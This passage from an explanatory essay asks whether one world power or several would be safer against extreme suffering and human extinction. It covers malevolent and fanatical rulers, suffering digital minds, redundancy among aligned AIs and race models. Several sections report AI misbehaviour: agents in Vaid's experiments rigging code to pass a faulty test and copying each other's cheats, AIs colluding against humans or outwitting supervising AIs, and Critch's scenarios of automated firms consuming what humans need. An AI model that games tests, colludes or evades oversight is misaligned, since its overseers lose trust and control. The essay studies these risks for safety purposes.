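*What is malevolence?*, a later post that Althaus co-wrote, collects estimates of how common such people are. Psychopathy and narcissistic personality disorder each affect at least about 2% of the population. On a website where people can test themselves for dark traits, about 3% gave answers that Althaus and his co-authors would find concerning in anyone with significant influence over advanced AI. In a study of more than 37,000 responses, over 16% agreed that they would like to make some people suffer, even if they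 had to suffer too. People who choose to take such a test may be unusual, and those who agree with a statement may not act on it. But if ruthlessness helps people win power, these figures could understate the danger from whoever ends up in charge.

Althaus and Baumann ask readers to imagine Hitler or Stalin with an obedient superhuman AI and the technology to upload his mind to a computer, which would make him immortal. Nobody would be left to restrain him. He could also create digital minds simply to torment them. Better methods of making AI obey would not help, because this AI already does exactly what he wants.

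Ideology and circumstances may explain atrocities better than a leader's personality does, and Althaus and Baumann agree that extremist ideologies have plausibly mattered more. They admit that people may look for dark traits mainly in leaders who have done great harm, and they call the evidence linking malevolent leaders to wider risks "fairly weak". Still, Khrushchev and Gorbachev broadly shared Stalin's ideology and caused far less harm. Personality should matter even more when a ruler has no colleagues, courts or generals to satisfy.

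The danger also depends on how the single power arises. A violent struggle would favor ruthless people, while Althaus and Baumann think democracies plausibly select more trustworthy leaders. Even rulers chosen by lottery would be no more malevolent than the general population. Ruth could therefore reject a single power that began with a coup or a conquest but accept one whose citizens could vote its leaders out.

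### Fanatical rulers

A ruler might also torment people out of conviction. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, another essay that Althaus co-wrote, defines a fanatic as someone who is absolutely certain, divides humanity into a sacred "us" and an evil "them", and is willing to use any means. It counts fanaticism as a major driver of eight of the ten worst atrocities since 1800.

A fanatic with enough power might decide that justice requires endless punishment. Althaus and his colleagues surveyed 3,082 adults in six countries and analyzed the 1,084 who met their inclusion criteria. They asked whether people should create hell, if it does not exist, to punish all evil people with extreme suffering forever. In the United States, Britain and Pakistan, 11–14% of respondents agreed, separately chose "forever" when asked how long the worst people should be in unbearable pain, and said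 that at least 1% of humanity deserved this. In China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey, 19–25% did all three.

These answers are weak evidence of what anyone would do with real power. The questions were abstract, many people answered inconsistently, and paid online respondents may click through a survey without much thought. But even if the true share were a tenth of what the survey found, it would be more than 1% of people.

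A ruler with a superintelligent adviser might realize that such beliefs were wrong. Althaus, in *David Althaus's Shortform*, doubts that this would always happen. Some fanatics might see giving up their beliefs as the greatest possible evil, and use AI to make the world fit them instead. A sycophantic AI might even do this without instructions, by building the heaven and hell its owner expected to find.

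The danger may extend beyond people who look like fanatics. In a comment on *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, a doctoral student in sociology pointed out that the United States supported the 1965–66 massacres in Indonesia, which killed between 500,000 and a million people, while presenting liberal democracy as a force for freedom. A reply defending the essay said that fanatical anti-communism drove the killing, and that a free press, courts and elections help democracies correct such failures. A single world power would need to have all of those checks within itself.

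### Indifferent rulers

People slaughtered an estimated 68 billion animals for food in 2012. Few of them wanted the animals to suffer, but factory farming was the cheapest way to produce meat. A superintelligence that ruled alone might treat digital minds the same way.

Sotala and Gloor describe superintelligence as a possible cure for s-risks and a possible cause of them. With humane values, a superintelligent singleton could prevent almost any kind of mass suffering. It could ban cruel entertainments, such as games full of digital characters that really feel their injuries, and stop competition from rewarding miserable workers. If it had no concern for suffering, it could create suffering on the same scale through its ordinary work.

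Some of this suffering could occur in the ruler's workers, including the sentient subroutines described earlier. Pain seems to have evolved because it guides behavior, and it may be the simplest way to do so. A ruler that cared only about results might therefore build workers that feel pain. It might have less use for joy. On one psychological theory, negative emotions prompt specific reactions, such as fleeing, while joy encourages play, which builds skills and friendships over time. A ruler that gave its workers everything they needed for their jobs might want the quick reactions but not the play. It could then fill the universe with minds that are often afraid or in pain and almost never happy.

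A superintelligence might also create simulated people detailed enough to be conscious, experiment on them to understand human psychology, and then delete them. It could simulate the evolution of life on Earth, including the suffering of wild animals, to estimate whether it was likely to meet aliens. Writers on the subject call such harm to simulated minds *mind crime*.

Decent-sounding values might not prevent these outcomes. An AI that cared only about humans could ignore every other mind. An AI that wanted to maximize happiness might settle space with suffering robots if kinder designs took longer to develop. By one estimate that Sotala and Gloor cite, each second of delay means losing 10^14 potential lives.

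They also warn that an AI with nearly the right values could cause more suffering than one with goals unrelated to human values. An AI that learned from history might give too much weight to old ideas about when suffering is proper. In Victorian London, for example, some people opposed anesthesia in childbirth because it might cause "lascivious" dreams.

Sotala and Gloor add that the evolutionary reasons for human empathy may not apply to a singleton, because it has no equals and so no strategic reason to care how anyone else feels. This gives only limited support to having several powers, since rivals give an AI a reason to consider other powers that could hurt it, but not its own digital workers, who can't. A factory owner can treat competitors fairly and still mistreat the staff. An AI would have a strategic reason to treat its workers better only if another power cared about them and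 could offer something in return.

### Nowhere to escape to

Bostrom notes that when a country goes bad, other countries may overtake it economically, invade it or take in some of its people. Their inventions may eventually reach it, and their success may inspire reform or revolution. If a singleton went bad, there would be no outside power to limit the damage in these ways.

History suggests that losing rival states would be serious. According to *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, internal protest has never overthrown the most totalitarian regimes. Foreign armies removed the Nazis and the Khmer Rouge, while Stalin and Mao kept power until they died. Many Jewish scientists escaped Nazi Germany and helped its enemies defeat it. South Koreans are more than twenty times as wealthy as North Koreans, a difference that North Koreans could hold against their government if they were free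 to make the comparison. Under a worldwide regime, nobody would have another country to flee to or to compare with their own.

AI could also remove the remaining ways for a tyranny to end. Bostrom suggests that surveillance and mind control might let a singleton prevent every internal challenge and last forever. A tyrant whose mind was uploaded might also never die.

But outside help is unreliable today. North Korea's economy is tiny, yet its weapons deter other countries from intervening. Governments often have little interest in helping people abroad, and some have armed fanatics to fight a common enemy, as the United States did in Afghanistan in the 1980s. A digital mind running on its owner's computers would have even more trouble escaping than a North Korean does, however many free countries there were.

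A well-designed singleton could provide some of the benefits of having neighbors. Bostrom suggests that it might deliberately keep a variety of societies within it. If people could move freely between these societies, they would have some refuge from a bad local government and some examples of better ones. This would not help if the authority at the top were bad, since it could close the borders or abolish the better societies.

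### What a caring minority could bargain for

Most people may never care much about digital workers. In *Risk factors for s-risks*, a post for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Baumann argues that even a little concern could prevent much of the suffering if politics produces fair compromises. Much suffering is probably avoidable, and better technology might make it easy to avoid, as better stunning methods have for some animals at slaughter.

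Suppose a tenth of the population cares about digital minds and earns a tenth of the world's income. Everyone else is indifferent to these minds but would dislike paying for a ban on designs that cause them pain. If the ban cost 1% of total income, the minority could cover it all by giving up a tenth of its own income. Under a dictator who already owned everything, the minority would have nothing to offer in exchange for the ban.

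This argument supports sharing power, which isn't quite the same as having several powers. A democratic world government could make the same bargain with its minority. Five dictatorships might all ignore theirs, although a compassionate sixth power could pay them to adopt the ban. But paying would also show the dictators that the sixth power was a promising target for extortion.

Some disputes may have no easy compromise. Baumann warns that powerful factions with sharply opposed values may override everyone else's moral concerns. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* adds that fanatics often regard compromise as betrayal. A ruler who believes that certain people deserve to suffer wants the suffering itself, so a painless substitute has no appeal.

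### Several rulers who cannot be stopped

Sharing power can also give more people the chance to be cruel. Sotala and Gloor imagine that the makers of the first superintelligence tell it to give every living human a planet or a galaxy, with no rules about what happens there. Some of the owners would almost certainly use their territory for cruelty on a huge scale.

Military technology would affect whether anyone could stop an abusive ruler. Baumann thinks strong defense could be an even bigger concern for s-risks than strong offense, which writers on war usually worry about because it may tempt states to strike first. If no one can successfully attack a territory, no one can deter its ruler from abusing the people or digital minds inside. Medieval castles gave their owners some of this protection, and the distances between galaxies might give much more.

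Dividing the world among several rulers can make universal cruelty less likely without reducing the expected amount of suffering. Suppose a single ruler of the whole world has a 2% chance of being cruel, and that cruelty would cause 1,000 units of suffering. The expected amount is 20 units. If the world were instead divided into ten equal territories that nobody could invade, each ruler might have an independent 2% chance of being cruel and causing 100 units. The expected amount would still be 20. The chance that every territory has a cruel ruler would fall almost to zero, but the chance that at least one has a cruel ruler would rise from 2% to about 18%.

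Dividing power therefore reduces expected suffering in this example only if the rulers influence each other, or if division makes cruel people less likely to rule. Neighbors might rescue victims, attract emigrants, threaten sanctions or pay for better treatment. If defenses are so strong that none of this works, Ruth gains nothing on average from having ten rulers.

The scale of a future in space makes this worse. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* points out that the small size of today's fanatical regimes limits the harm they do. If fanatics permanently held even 1% of the reachable universe, they could cause astronomical suffering. The essay tentatively suggests a universal law against deliberately inflicting extreme suffering on any unwilling sentient being. Baumann also thinks enforcing a few basic rules could prevent the worst outcomes, even among people with very different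 values.

Someone would have to enforce such a law inside every territory, against rulers with powerful AI and strong defenses. An authority able to do that would be close to a singleton, even if it enforced nothing else. Ruth might like such a narrow authority, but she would have to worry about who controlled it.

### Comparing the expected suffering

A rough calculation can show how these dangers trade off. The figures below are invented, and the units are arbitrary.

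| Arrangement | Extreme danger | Indifference | Expected suffering |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ruler | 2% chance of cruelty at 1,000 = 20 | 50% chance at 10 = 5 | 25 |
| Several powers | 3% chance of extreme conflict at 500 = 15 | 70% chance at 10 = 7 | 22 |

On these figures, Ruth should prefer several powers, even though their worst danger is more likely than the single ruler's. If better safeguards cut the chance of a cruel ruler from 2% to 1%, expected suffering under one ruler falls to 15, and she should prefer a single ruler. Expected suffering is the same under both arrangements when the chance of a cruel ruler is 1.7%. If a violent struggle raised that chance to 9%, as in the earlier example, expected suffering under one ruler would be 95.

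The table leaves out the chance that one of several powers is cruel. Suppose there is a 3% chance that a cruel ruler permanently holds a tenth of the world and causes 100 units of suffering there. This raises the score for several powers by 3, to 25, the same as for one ruler. If there were ten sealed territories, each with a 2% chance of such a ruler, this risk would add 20 instead, making several powers much worse than one.

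Research on personality could improve the estimate for cruelty. Questionnaires do little to screen leaders, because a clever malevolent person can lie. Althaus and Baumann suggest asking former colleagues, who are harder to fool, and eventually looking for brain activity that indicates malevolence, such as signs of pleasure at seeing someone in pain. They also warn that governments could use such tests to brand their opponents as psychopaths. Historical research could show which routes to power most often put malevolent people in charge.

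If the ruler might be an AI, evidence about the character of AI systems matters too. In July 2025 Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, made extremely antisemitic statements and called itself "MechaHitler". *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* proposes standard tests for fanatical traits that developers could run before releasing a model. A model that passed might still behave differently once nobody could correct it.

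The main uncertainty about indifference is which computer processes can suffer. Sotala and Gloor explain that suffering may require a certain kind of self-model, in which case an indifferent AI might rarely create it by accident. If very simple programs can suffer, the total amount of suffering could be enormous. In the table, indifference has a severity of 10. If the true severity were above 25, one ruler would be better, because several powers are more likely to include an indifferent one.

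Studies of how AIs bargain could improve the estimate for conflict, and studies of future weapons could show whether outsiders could stop an abusive ruler. Evidence for the severity scores of 1,000 and 500 is much harder to find, since nobody has seen either catastrophe. DiGiovanni thinks the worst s-risks are much less likely than human extinction, but outcomes this severe can decide the comparison even at a small probability. If extreme conflict were as bad as rule by a sadist, several powers would score 37, and Ruth would again prefer a single power.

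## Whether human survival is safer with one power or several

Daniel argues for several powers because if a single AI rules the world and turns out to have no use for humans, nothing else will be strong enough to stop it. If several AIs share power, the others might be able to. But having several AIs doesn't help if the same flaw makes them all fail, and it adds to the danger if they could go to war with one another. Writers who put survival first disagree about how often AIs would save humans from one another, and how often they would fail together or fight.

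### Why several AIs might protect humans

An AI is aligned if its values match humanity's. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein imagine that each new AI has a 10% chance of being aligned. If one superintelligence defeats all the others, humans have a 10% chance of living under an aligned ruler. If a large population of superintelligences shares the world, about a tenth of them will be aligned. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think humans would probably do better in the second case, because the aligned superintelligences would be powerful advocates for them.

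With one AI, the chance of survival is 10%. With many, it is roughly the chance that an aligned tenth can protect everyone. So even if Daniel isn't confident that a tenth is enough, he should prefer many AIs as long as he thinks the chance is better than 10% and the AIs don't destroy the world by fighting.

Humans might also matter as allies, as small states do in coalitions. Suppose two hostile AIs each control 48% of the world's military strength and humans the other 4%. Humans could not defeat either AI, but whichever side they joined would have a majority. If the AIs held 60% and 36% instead, human support would not change which side had the majority. The argument is therefore strongest when the leading AIs are closely matched, and even then the winner might not want humans as allies afterwards.

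Having several AIs would also give people more chances to learn from mistakes. If the first superintelligence takes over the world, its makers must get its values right at the first attempt, but if it is only one of several, people can study what went wrong and build the next one differently. Researchers in 2015 would have had little idea how to align GPT-4, and later developers worked out usable methods by trial and error on earlier, weaker language models.

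All of this assumes that one bad AI cannot destroy everything before the others respond. Human societies survive murderers because everyone else is much stronger in total and one murderer can kill only so many people. Whether the same would be true of AIs depends on how easy it is to attack compared with defending.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein illustrate this with computer security. Suppose a system has ten hidden flaws, and the attacker and defender each have time to find one. The defender is safe only if both find the same flaw, which happens 10% of the time. A defender who finds and fixes nine of the ten is safe 90% of the time. So attackers tend to have the advantage when both sides invest little, but it may pass to the defender as investment grows.

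Strong defenses have a drawback for Daniel too. If they stop a misaligned AI from destroying its rivals, they also stop an aligned AI from removing a misaligned one. Both could then exist for a very long time, and humans would have to survive every crisis between them.

### The arithmetic of redundancy

Suppose each AI has a 70% chance of being aligned, whatever happens with the others, and humans survive if most of the AIs are aligned. With one AI, the chance of survival is 70%. With five, at least three must be aligned, so the chance is 83.7% (30.9% for exactly three, 36.0% for exactly four, and 16.8% for all five). Five AIs are therefore safer than one under these assumptions.

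War could cancel this gain. If war between the five AIs kills everyone in a fraction w of cases, the chance of survival is 0.837 × (1 − w), which is below 0.7 when w is more than about 16%.

The comparison reverses if AIs are usually misaligned. If each has a 30% chance of being aligned, a single AI gives a 30% chance of survival, while five AIs have a 16.3% chance of an aligned majority. The French mathematician Condorcet found the same pattern in juries in the eighteenth century. Adding jurors makes a majority verdict more reliable if each juror is right more often than not, and less reliable if each is usually wrong.

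But survival might not require a majority. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein write of a "critical mass" of aligned AIs, which could be smaller. The chance of survival changes enormously with the number needed:

| Aligned AIs needed | Each aligned with 70% chance | Each aligned with 30% chance | Each aligned with 10% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| The only AI | 70% | 30% | 10% |
| One of five | 99.8% | 83.2% | 41.0% |
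| Two of five | 96.9% | 47.2% | 8.1% |
| Three of five | 83.7% | 16.3% | 0.9% |
| All five | 16.8% | 0.2% | 0.001% |

In every column, five AIs are safer than one if a single aligned AI can shield humans from the rest, and less safe if any misaligned AI can kill everyone. So two people who agree on how hard it is to align an AI could reach opposite conclusions if they disagree about future weapons.

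The calculation is based on the number of AIs, but a single power could have several. One government could run five separately designed AIs that check each other. This might give Daniel much of the protection he wants from redundancy, with less danger of war than if there were several powers. But the government would then be a single point of failure. If its leader ordered something that would kill everyone, five obedient AIs would all help. To guard against that, Daniel would need AIs that could refuse the order or other governments that could resist it.

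### Whether AIs would fail separately

The table assumes that each of the five AIs is aligned or misaligned independently of the others, but real AIs may be much more alike than that. Developers train them on similar data, use similar methods and copy each other's successes. A company may also run millions of copies of one model, and if that model is misaligned, all the copies probably are.

Suppose there is a 50% chance that a shared feature makes all five AIs aligned or all five misaligned, and a 50% chance that each AI's alignment is independent of the others'. If each has a 70% chance of being aligned and survival requires a majority to be aligned, five AIs give a 76.8% chance of survival, compared with 83.7% if their alignment were fully independent. A risk of fatal war of about 9% would cancel the advantage over a single AI. If the AIs were certain to turn out the same way, having five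 would be no safer than having one.

Similar AIs could also make people falsely confident. Gradient Institute's *Scaling sameness* points out that when AIs share a weakness and all make the same mistake, their overseers see several systems that checked the work and agreed. An operator might take this agreement as proof that the safeguards worked.

AIs that started out behaving well could also pick up bad behavior from each other. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested this in 17 experiments with 20,111 AI agents. Each agent was given a programming problem with one faulty automatic test that correct code would fail, because passing it required a wrong answer. The agents' instructions were not to tailor their code to the tests, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task as specified. An agent cheated if it rigged its code to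 pass the faulty test.

When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Other agents worked in teams and could open a file of their teammates' earlier code, where each piece was labeled to show whether it had passed. Of the agents who saw an accepted cheat in the file, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

These rates show how wrong it could be to assume that agents act independently. If five agents each had a 7% chance of cheating and acted independently, most of them would cheat in about 0.3% of cases. If nearly all of them copied the first one to cheat, most would cheat whenever any one did, or in about 30% of cases.

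Catching cheats only partly prevented further cheating. In one experiment an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents who then saw a cheat in the file still cheated. Warnings from honest agents worked better if they came early. After a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents cheated when the file did not show whether the earlier cheat had passed, compared with 82% when it showed that the cheat had passed.

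Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents and planted one persistent cheater in each. Every agent could see six neighbors' work, but not which work had passed. In the networks where honest agents stayed silent, the share of agents cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Where they posted warnings, it reached only 12%. Agents mostly picked up cheating from their neighbors. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbor, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of those with none.

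Rigging a test is very different from attacking humanity, and the agents may have copied the cheat partly because it was the only working method they had seen. The cheating also did not always carry over to a second problem. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat were more likely to cheat on a second problem in the same conversation (70%, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty file). But when the large networks moved on to a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated.

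The differences between models are more encouraging for Daniel. The first 14 experiments all used one OpenAI model, so they mainly show how copies of a single system influence each other. When Vaid showed accepted cheats to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, the model reported the faulty test in all 84 cases and never copied the cheat. Vaid also cites a study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5, so one company's models aren't always safer. Still, the Opus result suggests that five AIs from different developers would give more protection than five copies of one AI.

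### War between great powers

A world with several powers can have a world war. *Great power conflict*, from the career-advice organization 80,000 Hours, puts the chance of a war between great powers before 2050 at about one in three. Most wars stay fairly small, but a few, such as the Second World War, become enormous. In a standard dataset of 95 wars since 1816, the median war caused 8,000 battle deaths, but the largest wars raised the average to 334,000.

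The political scientist Bear Braumoeller fitted a statistical model to these data. It implies that any given war has at least a 1 in 3,300 chance of causing human extinction, so 50 wars in a century would carry a risk of about 1.5%. 80,000 Hours thinks this is too high, because a war that killed everyone would have to be more than 100 times as large as the Second World War, and leaders would have overwhelming reasons to stop first. But the model leaves out civilian deaths, and some of its data come from wars fought with cannons and horses. 80,000 Hours estimates the risk of an extinction-level war this century at between 0.025% and 1%.

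Even 1% is far below the 16% that would cancel the benefit of having five fairly reliable AIs. But Daniel gets that benefit only once, while the risk of war recurs every century. At 1% a century, the total risk passes 16% after about 1,800 years. At 0.025%, this takes about 71,000 years. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein acknowledge that if conflict is likely to persist, humanity might be safer taking a single gamble on one AI, but on balance they favor several. Daniel would worry less about later centuries if he expected people to settle other planets, since a war on Earth would then be less likely to reach everyone.

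Estimates of extinction risk based on human wars could be much too low for wars between AIs. Human leaders need food, breathable air and living citizens, but a misaligned AI might need none of these. It would then have less reason to stop fighting before the war killed every human, even if neither side was trying to kill them.

War could also start and finish before anyone could intervene. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, the AI researcher Andrew Critch tells a story called "Flash War". Two countries use AI to watch each other's weapons, and each sets its system to retaliate automatically with everything it has. One system malfunctions, and the resulting war kills everyone. In another version, people make the final decision to retaliate, but the faulty system gives them false information and the outcome is the same. Better sensors would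 make the accident less likely, but the danger would remain as long as each country relied on threatening to annihilate the other.

### Weapons that almost anyone could use

Under Bostrom's *vulnerable world hypothesis*, some future invention may let small groups cause mass destruction, and civilization would then probably fall unless it became much better at preventing such attacks. Building a nuclear bomb takes rare materials and a large industrial effort, but nobody knew this in advance. In one example, Bostrom supposes it had taken only some glass, some metal and an electric current. If a million people could make such a bomb, and each had a 1 in 100,000 chance of using it in a given year, there would be about ten attacks a year.

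Biological weapons may come closest to this today. 80,000 Hours expects better biotechnology to make them cheaper, and notes that they seem harder to monitor from abroad than nuclear weapons. More states could then afford them, and a pathogen might spread far beyond its target.

Having several powers is worse for Daniel here because one failure is enough to kill everyone, as in the bottom row of the earlier table. Suppose each of five powers has a 99% chance of preventing a fatal attack from its own territory over the next century. The chance that all five succeed is about 95%, compared with 99% for a single power that could police the whole world equally well.

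A single power could reduce other risks too. *Singleton*, an essay on the risks and benefits of world government, argues that one government would make nuclear war less likely, respond to pandemics with a common strategy, and make it at least conceivable to regulate dangerous technology everywhere. It makes an exception for the risk of a stable tyranny, which might leave humanity alive but permanently ruin its prospects.

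A commenter on the essay replied that a world government would turn wars between states into civil wars and would still face terrorism, revolution and independence movements. This is a good objection to a weak world government. A true singleton could presumably prevent civil wars, but it might still fail to notice one person with a deadly virus.

### Competition that nobody controls

Humans could also lose control of the world without a war. Critch's other main story, "Production Web", begins with companies that sell software for managing businesses. The software works so well that firms using it overtake the rest, and soon even chief executives hand over their jobs to it. Automated companies then start trading mainly with one another. They make robots, buildings and better software, and eventually they need nothing from companies run by people.

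For a while, humans enjoy very cheap goods, which makes it hard for a regulator or court to show that anyone is being harmed. By the time people realize that the companies' goals are incompatible with human survival, the factories are well defended and supply much of what people need to live. The companies gradually use up or destroy farmland, drinking water and oxygen, until humans can no longer survive.

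Critch tells the story several times with different details. Software replaces the managers first in one version and the engineers first in another. In a third, banks automate themselves to keep up, and countries with strict rules either loosen them or fall behind. Every version ends the same way because competitive pressure to produce drives them all. Critch calls this a "robust agent-agnostic process", one that tends to continue no matter who carries out each step. A harmless example is a group of friends walking to a restaurant. If one wanders off, the others keep going, and it doesn't much matter who walks in front.

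Fixing or shutting down one company's AI would do little, since a competitor would take its place. Critch recommends making AIs care strongly about human survival and reducing the competitive pressure.

One objection is that an automated company could remain loyal to its owners, and an AI that served the shareholders would not use up the air they breathe. Critch's companies behave differently because their goals emerged from training that rewarded productive business practices, and nobody fully understands the result. The story therefore depends on some misalignment as well as competition. But owners could also cause harm with loyal AIs, since each company might profit from using up shared resources.

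Competition might also reduce the aligned share of the population. Suppose aligned and misaligned AIs begin with equal resources. The misaligned AIs grow by 10% a year, and the aligned ones grow by 9% because they spend some of their resources on looking after people. The aligned AIs would hold about 29% of all resources after a century, and less than a tenth after about 240 years. If a tenth was the critical mass, humans would then be in danger even though every aligned AI had stayed aligned. The aligned AIs could prevent this by agreeing with the misaligned AIs to limit growth, or by holding territory nobody could take from them.

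*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a slower process that can happen without any AI seeking power. It argues that economies and governments serve people fairly well partly because they need people. For more than a century, around 60% of American output went to paying for labor, and consumers' wages gave businesses a reason to make what consumers wanted. Governments likewise depend on citizens to pay taxes and staff their offices.

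If AI does human work better and more cheaply, states and companies no longer need people. A state that taxes AI companies instead of workers has less reason to listen to voters. Companies that have replaced their staff can spend their growing profits on persuading the public and changing the law, which lets them replace more people. Anyone who refuses to replace people with AI falls behind competitors who do.

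At first, people might lose only relative power. They could live well on investments or government payments while AI systems made more and more of the world's decisions. Later, AI businesses might outbid them for land, energy and raw materials, and many people could no longer afford basic necessities even though the economy was extremely rich. Kulveit and colleagues think this could plausibly end in extinction, and they stress that making each AI obey its designers would not be enough to prevent it.

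Critch and Krueger (2020) had already described similar dangers in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, which lists the economic displacement of humans and their growing dependence on machines among the social conditions that could lead to extinction. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) likewise classifies gradual loss of control as a risk that arises from many agents and has no single defining event. But these scenarios depend on AI continuing to improve and spread, as *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out in its critique of them.

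It is less clear that a single power would solve the problem. A world government could forbid companies to replace human decision-makers, and no foreign rival could exploit the delay. That would remove the competitive pressure in both accounts. But if the world government ran on AI labor, it would need its citizens no more than a national government would, and with no rivals it could neglect them without falling behind. A single power would help Daniel here only if its laws or its leaders' values kept people in control after it stopped needing them.

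### Whether the number matters if no AI is aligned

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reject the hope that superintelligences would keep one another in check for humanity's benefit. *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that many AIs could respect one another's property without respecting anything that belongs to humans. A farmer who takes eggs from his hens doesn't get a reputation as a thief among his neighbors. European empires fought each other for centuries, yet they divided most of Africa among themselves.

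AIs might also have ways of building trust that humans couldn't use. Two AIs could inspect each other's minds for signs of treachery, or jointly design a third AI to carry out their agreement. Humans would not understand the designs well enough to know whether an AI would cheat them. Yudkowsky and Soares add that the AIs might merge or build a single successor to pursue all of their goals. The world could then become unipolar through an agreement that excludes humans.

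On this view, laws that put humans in charge would not help for long. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a city where mice legally own most of the property and make all the big decisions by running across a board with options written on it. It is easy to predict that the human residents would end this arrangement, even though no one can say exactly how.

They also doubt that people could stay safe by making AIs supervise each other. *What if we made AIs debate, compete with, or oversee each other?* compares this to a few children governing a city of sociopaths by rewarding informers from a chest of treasure, which might work until the sociopaths realized they could take the chest. A supervising AI must be clever enough to detect every trick and also be one that people can trust, and if people knew how to build such an AI, they would already have solved much of the problem. *A Common-Sense Case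 For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* raises the same concern about developers who create several AIs to play them off against each other.

Others expect powerful agents to be easier to live with. *What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do* argues that when such agents have different goals, they usually cooperate, avoid conflict or ignore one another. Humans would survive any of these, provided that agents ignoring them didn't use up their air and water. But the argument is about agents each of which is powerful, and Yudkowsky and Soares expect humans to be so slow and weak beside a superintelligence that it would gain nothing from a deal with them.

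Giving AIs legal rights might make deals with humans more attractive to them. According to *AI rights for human safety*, humans and AIs start in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does best by disabling the other first, even though conflict would badly harm both. The article proposes letting AIs own property, make contracts and sue for damages. For example, an AI might be able to seize human property worth 100 at a cost of 20, or gain 5 a year by trading with humans. A patient AI would prefer trade if it expected to keep trading for more than 16 years. If humans had so little to offer that trade was worth only 0.1 a year, it would have to expect 800 years of trade. Rights could therefore keep the peace while human work was still useful, but they might not protect people after that.

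Having several AIs would still help if even one of them were aligned and could bargain on humanity's behalf. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt this would happen because they think nobody knows how to build an aligned AI. If each of five AIs had a 1% chance of being aligned, the chance that at least one was aligned would be at most 5%. Even if one were always enough to save everyone, humans would die out at least 95% of the time. People who accept odds like these have much more reason to prevent anyone from building the first superintelligence than to argue about whether there should be one or five. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest backing off from AI development and trying to make humans more intelligent instead.

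## Whether trying to become the single power raises extinction risk

People who say they want one AI power may want any single winner, a particular country or company to win, or everyone else to stop building powerful AI. These wishes are easy to confuse, but they lead to different behavior.

Ruth has a direct reason to race only if she wants a particular side to win. If she wants one winner but doesn't mind who it is, she has no reason to hurry anyone. Bostrom thinks life from Earth will probably form a singleton eventually, citing the long trend from hunter-gatherer bands to chiefdoms, nations and regional alliances. If that trend would give Ruth what she wants anyway, a race adds danger for little gain. If she wants rivals to stop, she can support an agreement that stops her own country too.

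Daniel could also end up supporting a race. If he thought one country was about to dominate the world, he might urge its rival to catch up. The danger of racing is therefore a problem for both of them.

### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model, routinely cited in later papers on AI races, in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and an upper limit µ, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works. If the AI doesn't work, it causes a disaster.

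A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is its hostility toward the other teams. At e = 0 the team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the truth in 2013, because researchers knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was. All n teams are then in the same position, so they choose the same safety level s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, there are two effects:

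- Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is better for it than letting a rival win by s × e, because the winner's AI works with probability s and the team prefers its own success to a rival's by e. The expected gain is εse/µ.
- In the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway, its AI is now more likely to cause a disaster. The expected cost is ε/n.

Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the cost, so se/µ = 1/n, which gives:

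s = µ / (n × e)

If the formula gives more than 1, teams choose full safety. With a capability range of 1 and full hostility, teams choose a safety level of 0.5 when there are two of them, so the chance of disaster is 50%. When there are five, they choose 0.2 and the chance rises to 80%. If hostility falls to 0.5, two teams choose full safety and the risk disappears.

The capability range determines how much a team can gain by being reckless. If the range is 2, even two fully hostile teams choose full safety, since skill will usually decide the winner. If the range is close to zero, the teams are almost equal and any precaution could lose a team the race, so they take almost none.

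It would be natural to expect teams to behave better if they knew how they compared with their rivals. Armstrong and colleagues found that knowledge made the race more dangerous. Their formulas give the following chances of disaster when the capability range is 1:

| Teams and hostility | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, hostility 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
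| Two teams, hostility 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, hostility 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Five teams, hostility 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

When teams know only their own capability, the weak ones take the most risk. A weak team would rarely win anyway, so it has little to lose by lowering its safety level.

When everyone knows everything, the leader's safety level is its lead over the runner-up divided by the hostility, up to a maximum of 1. Suppose the leader is ahead by 0.3 and hostility is 1, the highest level. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.4, the runner-up could overtake it with a level just under 0.1, and would prefer even a small chance of success to losing. If the leader chooses 0.3, the runner-up can catch up only by abandoning safety completely, which gains it nothing. With hostility at 0.5, the leader would choose 0.6.

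More teams usually mean more danger, except when each team knows only its own capability and the range of capabilities is wide. Extra teams then make it less likely that a weak and reckless one will win. With a range of 5 and hostility of 0.5, the risk is 3% with two teams and about 1.3% with five.

Even with five teams, the model always ends with one winner, never with several teams surviving and sharing the world. Ruth and Daniel therefore cannot use it to decide whether one power or several would be safer afterwards. It supports having fewer and friendlier contestants, which is compatible with ending up with one power or several.

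### What later models change

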